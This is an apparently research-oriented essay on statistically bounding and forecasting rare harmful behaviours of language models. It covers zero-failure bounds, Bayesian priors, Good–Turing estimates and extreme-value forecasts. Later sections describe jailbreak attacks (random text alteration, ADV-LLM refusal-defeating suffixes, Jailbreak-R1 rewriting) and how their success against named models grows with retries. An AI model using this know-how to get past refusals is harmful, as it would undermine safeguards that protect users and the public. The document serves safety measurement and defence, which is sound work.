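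Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers whether anyone could prove that a model has no harmful prompts. The paper argues that deciding whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard for feedforward networks, which means no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. The problem is undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation, so no method can always give the right answer. These results concern procedures that must work for every network and do not imply that any particular network has a harmful prompt. For example, a network that gives the same refusal to every input is easy to certify.

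## What a test with no failures shows

No known method can prove in general that no prompt will make a language model behave harmfully, so developers rely on tests. When a behaviour is rare, these tests usually find no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 outputs per model typically contain no failure of the kind it studies. Such a result puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but any conclusion about where the rate lies below that limit depends almost entirely on what the tester assumed before the test.

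### The 3/N bound

In the simplest model, every trial fails with the same probability r, independently of the others. This holds even if p(x) varies, as long as the tester draws a fresh prompt from D for every output. The chance of a clean test of N trials is then

P(no failures) = (1 − r)ᴺ

If each of N independent tests has probability r of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)^N. The 95 per cent upper bound on r is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the 3/N rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. At N = 30, the exact bound is 9.5 per cent and the rule gives 10 per cent.

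After 10,000 trials with no failures, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴. At that failure rate, a service that answered a billion queries would produce 300,000 failures. The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(s · N), so a judge that detects one failure in five raises the bound to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 per cent means that if r were above the bound, a test would finish without failures at most 5 per cent of the time. This is different from the probability that r lies below the bound, since assigning a probability to r requires a prior.

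### How far the answer depends on the prior

The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) prior, whose density is proportional to r^(a−1) · (1 − r)^(b−1). Multiplying it by (1 − r)ᴺ gives another Beta distribution, with parameters a and b + N and mean

a / (a + b + N)

The table applies three priors to the same 10,000 clean trials.

| Prior | Posterior mean of r | 95% upper limit | Expected failures in a billion queries |
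|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 50,000 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 |

More clean trials would lower all three means, but the ratio between them would stay at about 100 to 50 to 1. A clean test rules out high rates but barely distinguishes between low ones. A model with r = 10⁻⁶ passes 99 per cent of the time, and one with r = 10⁻¹² passes practically always. The test therefore barely changes the relative probabilities that the prior gives to rates far below 1/N. Beta(0.01, 1) is a strong assumption about those rates, since it puts half of its probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. In that row the upper limit is lower than the mean, because nearly all of the mean comes from the 5 per cent of probability above the limit.

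The three means would mostly agree if the test had found a few failures. With five failures, they would lie between 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.0 × 10⁻⁴.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no prior is neutral when a test has no failures. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their probability on rates above 0.5, which hardly anyone would believe of a medical side effect. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays without a serious reaction, while the old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients. The 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent. A prior centred on the old agent's risk gives a posterior mean of 0.022 per cent and an upper limit of 0.11 per cent. Someone testing a language model could use the previous model's rate in the same way, but that rate often comes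 from a test that also had no failures.

### Allowing for a rate of exactly zero

A Beta prior gives no probability to r = 0. Suppose a tester instead gives probability π to the hypothesis that the system never fails and spreads the rest over positive rates. After N clean trials, the probability of r = 0 is

π / (π + (1 − π) · E[(1 − r)ᴺ])

where E[(1 − r)ᴺ] is the average chance that a system which can fail would pass the test. Take π = 0.1 and N = 10,000. If the positive rates are uniform between 0 and 1, that average is about 1 in 10,000, and the probability of a perfect system jumps from 10 to 99.9 per cent. If a system that can fail always does so at a rate of 10⁻⁵, it passes 90 per cent of the time, and the probability rises only to 10.9 per cent. The expected number of failures in a billion queries is 90 in the first case and about 8,900 in the second.

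Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the uniform prior's caution deceptive for this reason. The prior looks pessimistic before the test because it gives a faulty system an expected failure rate of one half, but such a system is very easy to rule out with a test that has no failures. A single failure, however, reduces the probability of r = 0 to zero under any prior.

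For a language model under full sampling, π should usually be zero from the start, because every finite text has a positive probability. A positive π makes more sense under greedy decoding or a restrictive output format. Strigini and Povyakalo also allow the probability mass to be near zero instead of exactly at zero. A failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would serve the same purpose as a rate of zero, since it gives a one in a million chance of any failure in a billion queries.

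### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can honestly state a whole prior distribution, but some can defend one or two facts about it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only those facts and finds the worst posterior result among all the priors consistent with them. Researchers developed it for safety-critical software such as reactor protection systems. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) traces the need for it to the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Experts there could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the main protection software, and the regulators accepted 10⁻³ without stating how confident anyone was in either figure.

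Suppose a tester says only, "I am 90 per cent sure that r is at most 10⁻⁶." Bishop and colleagues prove that, of the priors consistent with this statement, the one with the highest posterior mean puts all its probability on two failure rates. It puts 90 per cent on 10⁻⁶, the highest rate in the range the tester is 90 per cent sure of. It puts the other 10 per cent on the rate that raises the posterior mean most, which is about 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 trials without a failure. A much higher rate would raise the mean less because a system with that rate would almost certainly have failed the test, and a much lower rate would add little to the mean because it is so small. The table applies their formula to this test.

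| Prior confidence that r ≤ 10⁻⁶ | Worst-case mean before the test | After 10,000 clean trials | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 29,000 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,900 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,400 |

The test greatly improves the worst case, because before it the doubtful part of the prior could sit at r = 1. But no amount of clean testing brings the worst case below 10⁻⁶, because the tester hasn't specified how belief is spread below that rate. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the tester also state a belief about a lower rate, or a probability of perfection, but they warn that experts judge extreme tails badly.

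Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars, asking for 95 per cent posterior confidence that the rate is at most r₁. The prior belief is a confidence c that the rate is at most some much lower goal r₀. In the worst prior, the remaining probability sits just above r₁, where it is hardest to rule out. The posterior odds are then c/(1 − c) · exp(N · (r₁ − r₀)), and setting them to 19 (95 to 5) gives

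N = ln[19 · (1 − c)/c] / (r₁ − r₀)

In this example, r₁ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles, and the goal is a hundred times lower. The 3/N rule requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million miles with c = 0.9 and 476 million with c = 0.1. At c = 0.5 the two methods almost agree, because ln 19 is 2.94, close to the 3 in the 3/N rule.

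The saving comes entirely from c, so the tester needs good reasons for the value of c. Zhao and colleagues would base it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, because nobody can yet prove that the machine-learning parts are correct. A chatbot has few such subsystems, although a simple filter on its outputs might be one.

The worst prior also depends on the claim. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate the minimum chance that a future run will have no failures, given a stated prior probability that the system is perfect. If that probability is 50 per cent, a clean test guarantees at least an 83 per cent chance that an equally long run will also be clean. For a run of a billion queries after 10,000 clean trials, the guarantee is only 50.003 per cent, so the test adds almost nothing to the original belief.

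In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) measure how much a complete prior adds to a conclusion without being noticed. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials give a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 will all be clean. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of r, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and use the worst prior that matches those probabilities. The same claim then requires 46,861 clean trials. They add that even small departures from independence between trials can change such results significantly.

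Using a cautious upper bound for one number can lead to overconfidence about another. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the 3/N bound as the test's false-positive rate gives her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder, while the posterior mean from their preferred prior gives 5.3 per cent. Similarly, when correcting for a judge's errors, putting an upper bound on f into (q − f)/(s − f) lowers the estimated rate of harmful outputs.

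### Behaviours nobody has named

All these bounds concern a behaviour that someone defined before the test. A model may also do things that no tester thought to look for. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the total probability of everything that a sample has missed:

missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / N

Suppose reviewers sort 1,000 outputs into 900 ordinary answers, 80 refusals, 12 cases of flattery, 4 invented quotations and 4 oddities, each of a kind seen only once. The estimated chance that the next output will be of a new kind is 4/1,000, or 0.4 per cent.

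The estimate works because types seen once and types never seen are similarly rare. A type with probability q contributes q · (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹ to the expected share of outputs whose type occurs once, and q · (1 − q)ᴺ to the expected missing mass. Summed over all types, the two totals differ by at most 1/N. Suppose a model has a million different kinds of failure, each with probability 10⁻⁸, for a combined rate of 1 per cent. Only about ten of them would appear in a test of 1,000 outputs, once each. The estimate of the missing mass would correctly be about 1 per cent, and nearly all future failures would be of kinds that did not appear in the test.

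The outputs must be independent draws from the distribution in question, and the reviewers must fix the types without looking at the sample. If they counted every distinct text as a type, almost every output would occur only once and the estimate would be close to 100 per cent. That estimate would be correct for texts, but the reviewers couldn't use it to learn about behaviours. New kinds of output may also be harmless.

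The estimate can also be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the estimate's error that holds for any distribution. With 95 per cent probability, the error is at most 16 percentage points for N = 1,000 and 5 points for N = 10,000. Typical errors are far smaller, but lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 26 trillion outputs. If no type occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but this does not prove that nothing is missing, just as zero failures do not prove a failure rate of zero.

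Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply the estimate to training data, with facts as the types. If 20 per cent of the facts in a body of text occur only once, about 20 per cent of facts newly drawn from the same source will be absent from it. A model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements to which it gives similar probabilities have the right total probability. Such a model must give some probability to true statements absent from its training data. When the facts are arbitrary, it cannot distinguish these statements from plausible falsehoods, so it sometimes produces falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala see no such statistical reason for errors about systematic facts. *Innovation* (2026) proves that if there is any missing mass, a calibrated model gives positive probability to statements outside its training data, and that with high probability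 a fixed fraction of that probability goes to false statements.

### Trials needed for one in a million and one in a billion

The table shows how many trials without a failure are needed for 95 per cent confidence in a claim about a named behaviour's rate. The last two columns use Zhao and colleagues' formula, with a goal a hundred times lower than the claimed rate.

| Claim | 3/N rule | 90% prior confidence in the goal | 10% prior confidence in the goal |
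|---|---|---|---|
| r ≤ 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 0.75 million | 5.2 million |
| r ≤ 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 0.75 billion | 5.2 billion |

A model that only just meets the claim has a 95 per cent chance of failing the test. For an 80 per cent chance of passing three million trials, the true failure rate must be about 7 × 10⁻⁸, or one-thirteenth of the claimed rate. A test that allows one failure needs 4.7 million trials.

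Strigini and Povyakalo cite aviation's long-standing requirement that catastrophic failures have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight-hour, which many engineers consider impossible to demonstrate by testing. Three billion hours of testing would take about 340,000 years with a single aircraft. Language models are easier to test because developers can run many copies at once. At 500 tokens per reply and an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, three million replies would cost 1,500 dollars and three billion would cost 1.5 million dollars.

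Judging the replies is harder. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would flag about 3,000 harmless replies in the smaller test and three million in the larger one, and people would have to check them all before anyone could conclude that the test had no failures. Direct testing can therefore support a bound of 10⁻⁶ on the rate of one well-defined behaviour, but a bound of 10⁻⁹ would require a far more accurate judge than any described so far. Measuring a rate takes more trials than bounding it. A standard error of 10 per cent of the rate requires about 100 observed failures, which takes about 100 million trials at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and 100 billion at 10⁻⁹.

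## How the failure probability varies from prompt to prompt

A test that draws a fresh prompt for every output measures only the average failure rate r. Anyone who wants to fix the failures, or who sends the same prompt many times, also needs to know how the failure probability p(x) varies across prompts. The table compares two populations of prompts with the same r of 10⁻⁴. In the second population, 999 of every 1,000 prompts never fail.

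| | Every prompt fails with probability 10⁻⁴ | One prompt in 1,000 fails with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one failure in 10,000 samples each | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a prompt which has just failed fails again within 20 retries | 0.2% | 88% |

In the second population, a developer can collect failing prompts, look for common features, and train the model on them or block them. A fix that covers 90 per cent of the failing prompts cuts r by a factor of ten. This achieves nothing in the first population, because a prompt that has failed is no more likely to fail again than any other. There, the developer has to change the model's replies to all prompts or filter its outputs.

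The two populations also differ in how often users see failures when they resend a prompt. In the first, a user who resends any prompt about 7,000 times has an even chance of seeing at least one failure. In the second, most users could resend their prompt forever without seeing a failure, but a user with one of the bad prompts has about an even chance of seeing one within seven attempts.

### How the share of prompts without a failure falls

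Let U(k) be the share of prompts that have shown no failure after k samples each. A prompt with failure probability p survives k independent samples with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

U(k) = average of (1 − p(x))ᵏ over D

If every prompt has the same p(x), U(k) falls exponentially. Any variation slows the fall because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of (1 − p)ᵏ is never smaller than (1 − r)ᵏ. A forecaster who assumes p(x) = r for every prompt will therefore overestimate how many prompts fail under repeated sampling.

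For large k, the prompts that remain are mostly those with p(x) below about 1/k, so the result depends on how many prompts lie close to zero. Suppose that the density of p near zero is C · p^(a−1) for some a > 0. Since (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp) for small p,

U(k) ≈ C · ∫ p^(a−1) · e^(−kp) dp = C · Γ(a) · k^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Under repeated sampling, U(k) therefore falls as a power of k, and the exponent is set by the density near zero. A small a means that many prompts have a tiny p(x), and U(k) then falls slowly.

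The Beta(a, b) distribution, used as a prior in the previous section, has this form near zero. For Beta(0.5, 1), the formula gives U(k) ≈ 0.886/√k. About 8.9 per cent of prompts have still not failed after 100 samples (the exact figure is 8.8) and 0.89 per cent after 10,000, so reducing this share by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples. The average p(x) in this population is one third, and if every prompt failed with that probability, practically all of them would have failed at least once within 100 samples.

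The previous section's formula for the posterior mean also applies to a single prompt that has not yet failed. In the example, a prompt with no failures in 10,000 samples still has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing on the next one. The prior can now come from the results on other prompts instead of the tester's judgement.

### Measured power laws

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived this relationship in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to explain a puzzle in earlier data. When researchers sampled many attempts at each task in a benchmark, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. On any single task, the negative logarithm of the success rate should fall exponentially, and Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that it did. They proved that a density of the form above is sufficient for the power law in the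 average and, under mild regularity conditions, necessary.

In the first of the two data sets, the Pythia models, a family of small open models, attempted 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, so the "behaviour" was a correct answer. In the second, from Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker repeatedly altered each of 159 HarmBench requests at random, for example by changing capital letters, until a model complied. In this second set, p(x) is defined for each request and averages over the random alterations as well as the model's sampling. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest, and for the text attacks from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o Mini. Halving the fitted quantity takes 15 times as many attempts with an exponent of 0.256, and about four times as many with 0.492.

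Attackers' success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of requests with a very small p(x), since the attack eventually succeeded on every request.

Not all of these exponents describe the density near zero. The researchers fitted −log(1 − U(k)), which is close to U(k) only when U(k) is small. For GPT-4o Mini, the fitted curve implies that 4 per cent of requests remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, so the approximation is good there. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure is 45 per cent. The theorem concerns the limit of large k, and a straight line over a range in which nearly half the requests remain unbroken is weak evidence about that limit.

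The exponents also depend on the benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear because benchmark designers deliberately include tasks of widely varying difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. Ordinary user messages could have a quite different distribution of p(x). On a third benchmark, Angell and colleagues found a jump from 1.6 to 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, which a concentration of queries with p(x) near zero would explain.

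### Fitting a beta-binomial model

Nobody observes p(x) directly. A tester sees only that a prompt failed s times in n samples, and a prompt with no failures in 100 samples might have a p(x) of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹. The beta-binomial model allows for this uncertainty. It assumes that each p(x) comes from a Beta(a, b) distribution and that s then follows a binomial distribution, which gives

P(s) = C(n, s) · Be(s + a, n − s + b) / Be(a, b)

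where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s samples out of n and Be is the beta function. The tester finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable, and calculates U(k) from them for any k.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared the beta-binomial fit with the usual method of fitting a straight line to the measured success rates on logarithmic axes. The straight-line method is statistically flawed because the estimates for different k come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and because some estimates are much noisier than others. It often predicted success rates above 100 per cent. An earlier method by several of the same researchers sorted the observed shares s/n into bins before fitting a distribution. It put too much probability near zero and so underestimated the success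 rate at large k. The beta-binomial fit came closest to the rates measured with 10,000 samples per task, on mathematics, programming and harmful requests.

Kazdan and colleagues also allocated samples adaptively, always to the task with the fewest successes so far. In simulations this helped most when a few tasks were much harder than the rest, but they could not clearly isolate its benefit on the real data.

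The largest test on jailbreaks comes from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They ran three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, with two judges, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination they made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests. They then pretended to have only 100 attempts per request and predicted the share of requests that would yield within 1,000, using

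U(1,000) ≈ U(100) · (100/1,000)ᵃ

Here U(100) is the measured share, and only the exponent comes from the beta-binomial fit. The predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p(x), was wrong by 12.04 points, because it sets p(x) to zero for every request that had no successes in 100 attempts.

The table shows the results against GPT-4.1-mini, with a classifier from HarmBench as the judge. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write suffixes that defeat refusals, Jailbreak-R1 is a model trained to rewrite requests, and text augmentation changes letters at random.

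| Attack | Fitted a and b | Average p(x) from the fit | Yield within 1,000, simpler method | Yield within 1,000, beta-binomial | Yield within 1,000, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16, 0.44 | 27% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99, 3.94 | 20% | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| Text augmentation | 0.37, 2.14 | 15% | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |

ADV-LLM has the highest success rate on a single attempt and the lowest after 1,000. It succeeds almost every time on some requests and hardly ever on others, which gives it a small value of a. Text augmentation overtakes it by the fifteenth attempt. A ranking of attacks, or of models, by their average p(x) can therefore be wrong for an attacker who can retry.

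Feng and colleagues also invert the formula to estimate how many attempts would break a given share of requests. With the fitted values, text augmentation would need about 6,000 attempts per request to break 95 per cent of requests, and ADV-LLM would need about 20 million. These estimates are very sensitive to small errors in the exponent a. If ADV-LLM's exponent were 0.18 instead of 0.16, its estimate would drop to under three million.

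The predictions also understated the risk for nine of the 12 combinations and overstated it for two. In the worst case, 17.5 per cent of requests were predicted to remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, but the measured share was 11.4 per cent. All of these predictions extrapolate by only a factor of ten, so they give little support for extrapolating from 100 attempts to a million.

### When attempts are not independent

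The term (1 − p)ᵏ treats every retry as an independent draw from the same distribution. Under greedy decoding, retrying an identical prompt gives the same output. A user who retries within one conversation leaves the earlier refusals in the prompt, which may lower the chance of a failure. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the request may raise that chance. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such adaptive methods from their analysis. An operator can also suspend accounts that repeat a harmful request, after which U(k) stops falling for that user.

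Mistakes by the judge distort the curve even if the attempts are independent. With s and f again the shares of harmful and harmless outputs that the judge flags, the measured probability for a prompt is

f + (s − f) · p(x)

Missed failures shrink the measured p(x) by a constant factor, which leaves the exponent unchanged. But false positives keep the measured probability from falling below the false-positive rate f, which hides the part of the distribution that determines the exponent.

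The choice of judge made a large difference in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. After 1,000 attempts with text augmentation on Llama-3.1-8B, every attempt had failed for 2.4 per cent of requests according to the HarmBench classifier, and for 12.0 per cent according to GPT-4.1-mini. False positives could also explain why Llama 3 8B showed no power law in the older data, but only if the judge wrongly flagged its replies more often than those of the other models.

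### Prompts that never fail

A Beta distribution excludes p(x) = 0, so it predicts that every prompt will fail eventually. If a filter or a restrictive decoding rule makes a share π of prompts incapable of failure, then

U(k) = π + (1 − π) · U₊(k)

where U₊ is the curve for the other prompts. The curve levels off at π, as Feng and colleagues show in an extension of their model that they did not test on data.

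Suppose that 5 per cent of prompts never fail and that the failure probability p(x) of the rest follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution. Then 13.4 per cent of prompts are expected not to have failed after 100 samples each, and 7.7 per cent after 1,000. A power law through those two points predicts 1.4 per cent after a million samples, but the true figure is 5.1 per cent. These figures would be the same if the 5 per cent had p(x) = 10⁻¹² instead of zero.

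Feng and colleagues checked the Beta assumption with goodness-of-fit tests, and nine of the 12 combinations passed. They attribute the three failures to borderline results or to an excess of requests that almost never or almost always yield. With 159 requests, such tests can detect a badly wrong shape, but they have little power to detect a group that makes up 1 or 2 per cent of them.

### Two densities that agree up to 1,000 samples

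The density near zero must also follow a single power law, even where p(x) is too small to measure. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a curve that is the sum of two power laws, A/k^α + B/k^β, where A is much larger than B and α is larger than β. The first term dominates at small k, so a fit to those data recovers α, but the second term dominates at large k.

A pair of densities shows how large the error can be. In Beta(0.5, 1), the share of prompts with p(x) below any value q is √q, so 1 per cent of prompts lie below 10⁻⁴. The second density is identical above 10⁻⁴ and has the same 1 per cent below it, but spreads that 1 per cent with an exponent of a = 0.1 instead of 0.5. Half of those prompts then have a p(x) below 10⁻⁷, whereas in the first density half of them are below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. (The second density has a jump at 10⁻⁴, but smoothing it would barely change the results.)

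| Samples per prompt | Share without a failure, first density | Share without a failure, second density |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.83% | 8.83% |
| 1,000 | 2.80% | 2.82% |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | 1.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 0.60% |

In a benchmark of 159 prompts, four or five would have no failures after 1,000 samples under either density. After a million samples, the second density would leave nearly seven times as many without a failure as the first. The error could also go the other way. If none of the 1 per cent had p(x) below 2 × 10⁻⁵, practically every prompt would have failed after a million samples, and the data up to 1,000 samples would again look almost the same.

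A tester would need about two million prompts, or two billion outputs, to separate the two curves in the table by two standard errors at 1,000 samples per prompt. At 10,000 samples per prompt, roughly 12,000 prompts would be enough, or 120 million outputs. When the Beta assumption holds, the best allocation uses far fewer samples per prompt. For a budget of 10,000 samples in a simulated Beta population, Feng and colleagues found that the estimate of a was most precise with about ten samples on each of 1,000 prompts. Ten samples provide almost no information about a p(x) below 10⁻², so the precision comes from assuming that the shape at higher probabilities continues down to zero. Checking that assumption requires far more samples per prompt.

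## Forecasting the most failure-prone prompts from a small test

The prompts with p(x) close to zero determine how many requests withstand repeated attempts. At the other end of the distribution, a few prompts fail far more often than the rest. A service that receives 100,000 prompts will probably receive some that fail more often than any in a test of 1,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a way to estimate how much more often they fail.

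### The largest of many draws

Let Mₙ be the largest of n values drawn independently from one distribution. Mₙ usually grows with n, so a stable pattern appears only after shifting and rescaling it. Suppose there are constants cₙ > 0 and dₙ such that the distribution of (Mₙ − dₙ)/cₙ approaches a fixed distribution that is not concentrated on a single value. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, this limit must belong to one of three families, up to a further shift and rescaling.

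| Family | Probability that the rescaled maximum is at most x | Upper tail of the original distribution | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | thinner than any power of x | exponential, normal, log-normal |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−k)), for x > 0 | falls as a power of x | Pareto |
| Reversed Weibull | exp(−(−x)^k), for x < 0 | stops at a finite maximum | uniform, beta |

The exponential distribution gives the simplest derivation. One draw exceeds x with probability e^(−x), so all n draws stay below log n + x with probability

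(1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ → exp(−e^(−x))

The maximum therefore keeps the same spread as n grows, and its centre rises by log 10, about 2.3, with every tenfold increase in n.

The theorem requires independent draws from a single distribution, and it applies only if a limit exists. Some distributions, such as the number of coin tosses before the first head, have no such limit. The theorem also does not specify which family applies or how large n must be before the limit is a good approximation. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction for forecasters, uses human height as a cautionary example. A normal curve describes height well up to two or three standard deviations from the mean, but underestimates how extreme the tallest and shortest people are.

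### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the theory to elicitation probabilities. They give each prompt the score

ψ(x) = −log(−log p(x))

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p(x) and spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A p(x) of 10⁻⁶ gives −2.63, 10⁻⁴ gives −2.22, 0.5 gives 0.37 and 0.99 gives 4.6.

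Write S(ψ) for the share of prompts in D that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, so that

log S(ψ) ≈ a · ψ + b, with a < 0

To fit the line, a tester measures p(x) for m prompts and keeps the ten highest scores. About a share i/m of all prompts score at least as high as the i-th highest, so the tester plots log(i/m) against the score and finds a and b by least squares. A forecast for n prompts then uses the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives −log n = a · ψ + b, and therefore

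ψ = −(log n + b) / a

In the paper's equation 5, b has the opposite sign, which contradicts the line it comes from. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula as derived here.

Suppose the top 1 per cent of prompts start at p(x) = 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 per cent at 10⁻⁴. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For n = 100,000, the formula gives a score of −1.41, which corresponds to a p(x) of 1.7 per cent. Reversing the sign of b would give a p(x) of 98.6 per cent for n = 100, instead of the correct 10⁻⁶.

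Undoing the two logarithms turns the line into a power law:

−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

In the example, every tenfold increase in n divides −log p by 1.5. As n grows, −log p approaches zero and p approaches one, so the method assumes that a large enough sample would include prompts that fail almost every time. If training or a filter kept every prompt's failure probability below 10 per cent, the forecasts would be too high for large enough n.

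Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel family by analogy with pre-training, where the logarithm of a model's average loss (the negative log-probability of held-out text) falls steadily with the logarithm of the computation spent. Searching more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect log(−log p) for the worst prompt to fall in the same way with log n. The analogy is a reason to try fitting a line, but only measurements can show whether the line holds.

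### Three measures of risk

The fitted line yields forecasts of three quantities.

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest p(x) among n deployed prompts. The formula above gives a typical value for it, not an upper limit, because the maximum of n prompts exceeds the one-in-n score about 63 per cent of the time. For a value that the maximum exceeds only 5 per cent of the time, a forecaster would read the line at about 20 times n. In the example, this raises the forecast from 1.7 to about 9 per cent.
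- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The line gives e^b · (−log τ)^(−a), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the example for τ = 0.5. It differs from the behaviour rate r, which averages p(x) over all prompts.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model gives one sampled output to each of n prompts. For given prompts it equals 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)). If the line in the example described all prompts, r would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and the aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts about 12 per cent.

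Aggregate risk is about seven times the worst-query risk in this example because many prompts with a lower p(x) also contribute. Jones and colleagues likewise found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt has a high p(x).

### Forecasts compared with measurements

The experiments used Anthropic models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main experiment covered 19 dangerous biological and chemical topics. For each topic, the researchers wrote a question and one target sentence that answered it. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote 100,000 prompts per question, meant to draw out the answer without containing it. The researchers discarded prompts that included a keyword from the answer. They calculated the probability of the exact target sentence from the next-token probabilities, so they didn't need to sample responses or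 use a judge.

They then pretended to have tested only 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve and extrapolates from it.

| | Gumbel-tail line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
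| Behaviour frequency, average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. Given that share, the error of 1.7 is probably in natural logarithms rather than base ten, which makes it a factor of about five. That is small compared with the range of the measured probabilities, which spanned tens of orders of magnitude, but it would matter to a developer deciding whether the worst prompt fails 2 or 10 per cent of the time.

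Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the line's average log error by 0.68 and the baseline's by only 0.08. For forecasts such as one from 900 prompts to 90,000, Anthropic's summary of the research reports a higher success rate, with 86 per cent within a factor of ten.

In a smaller experiment meant to cover harmful answers in any wording, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and measured the share that contained the keyword. This is a crude measure, since a warning against mixing two chemicals could also contain the keyword. Many, but not all, of the tails were roughly straight. The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest value in the test as the forecast. (The paper gives the absolute error as 0.172 in one place and 0.12 in another.) When the highest p(x) was below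 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in deployment, 75 per cent of forecasts were also above 0.5.

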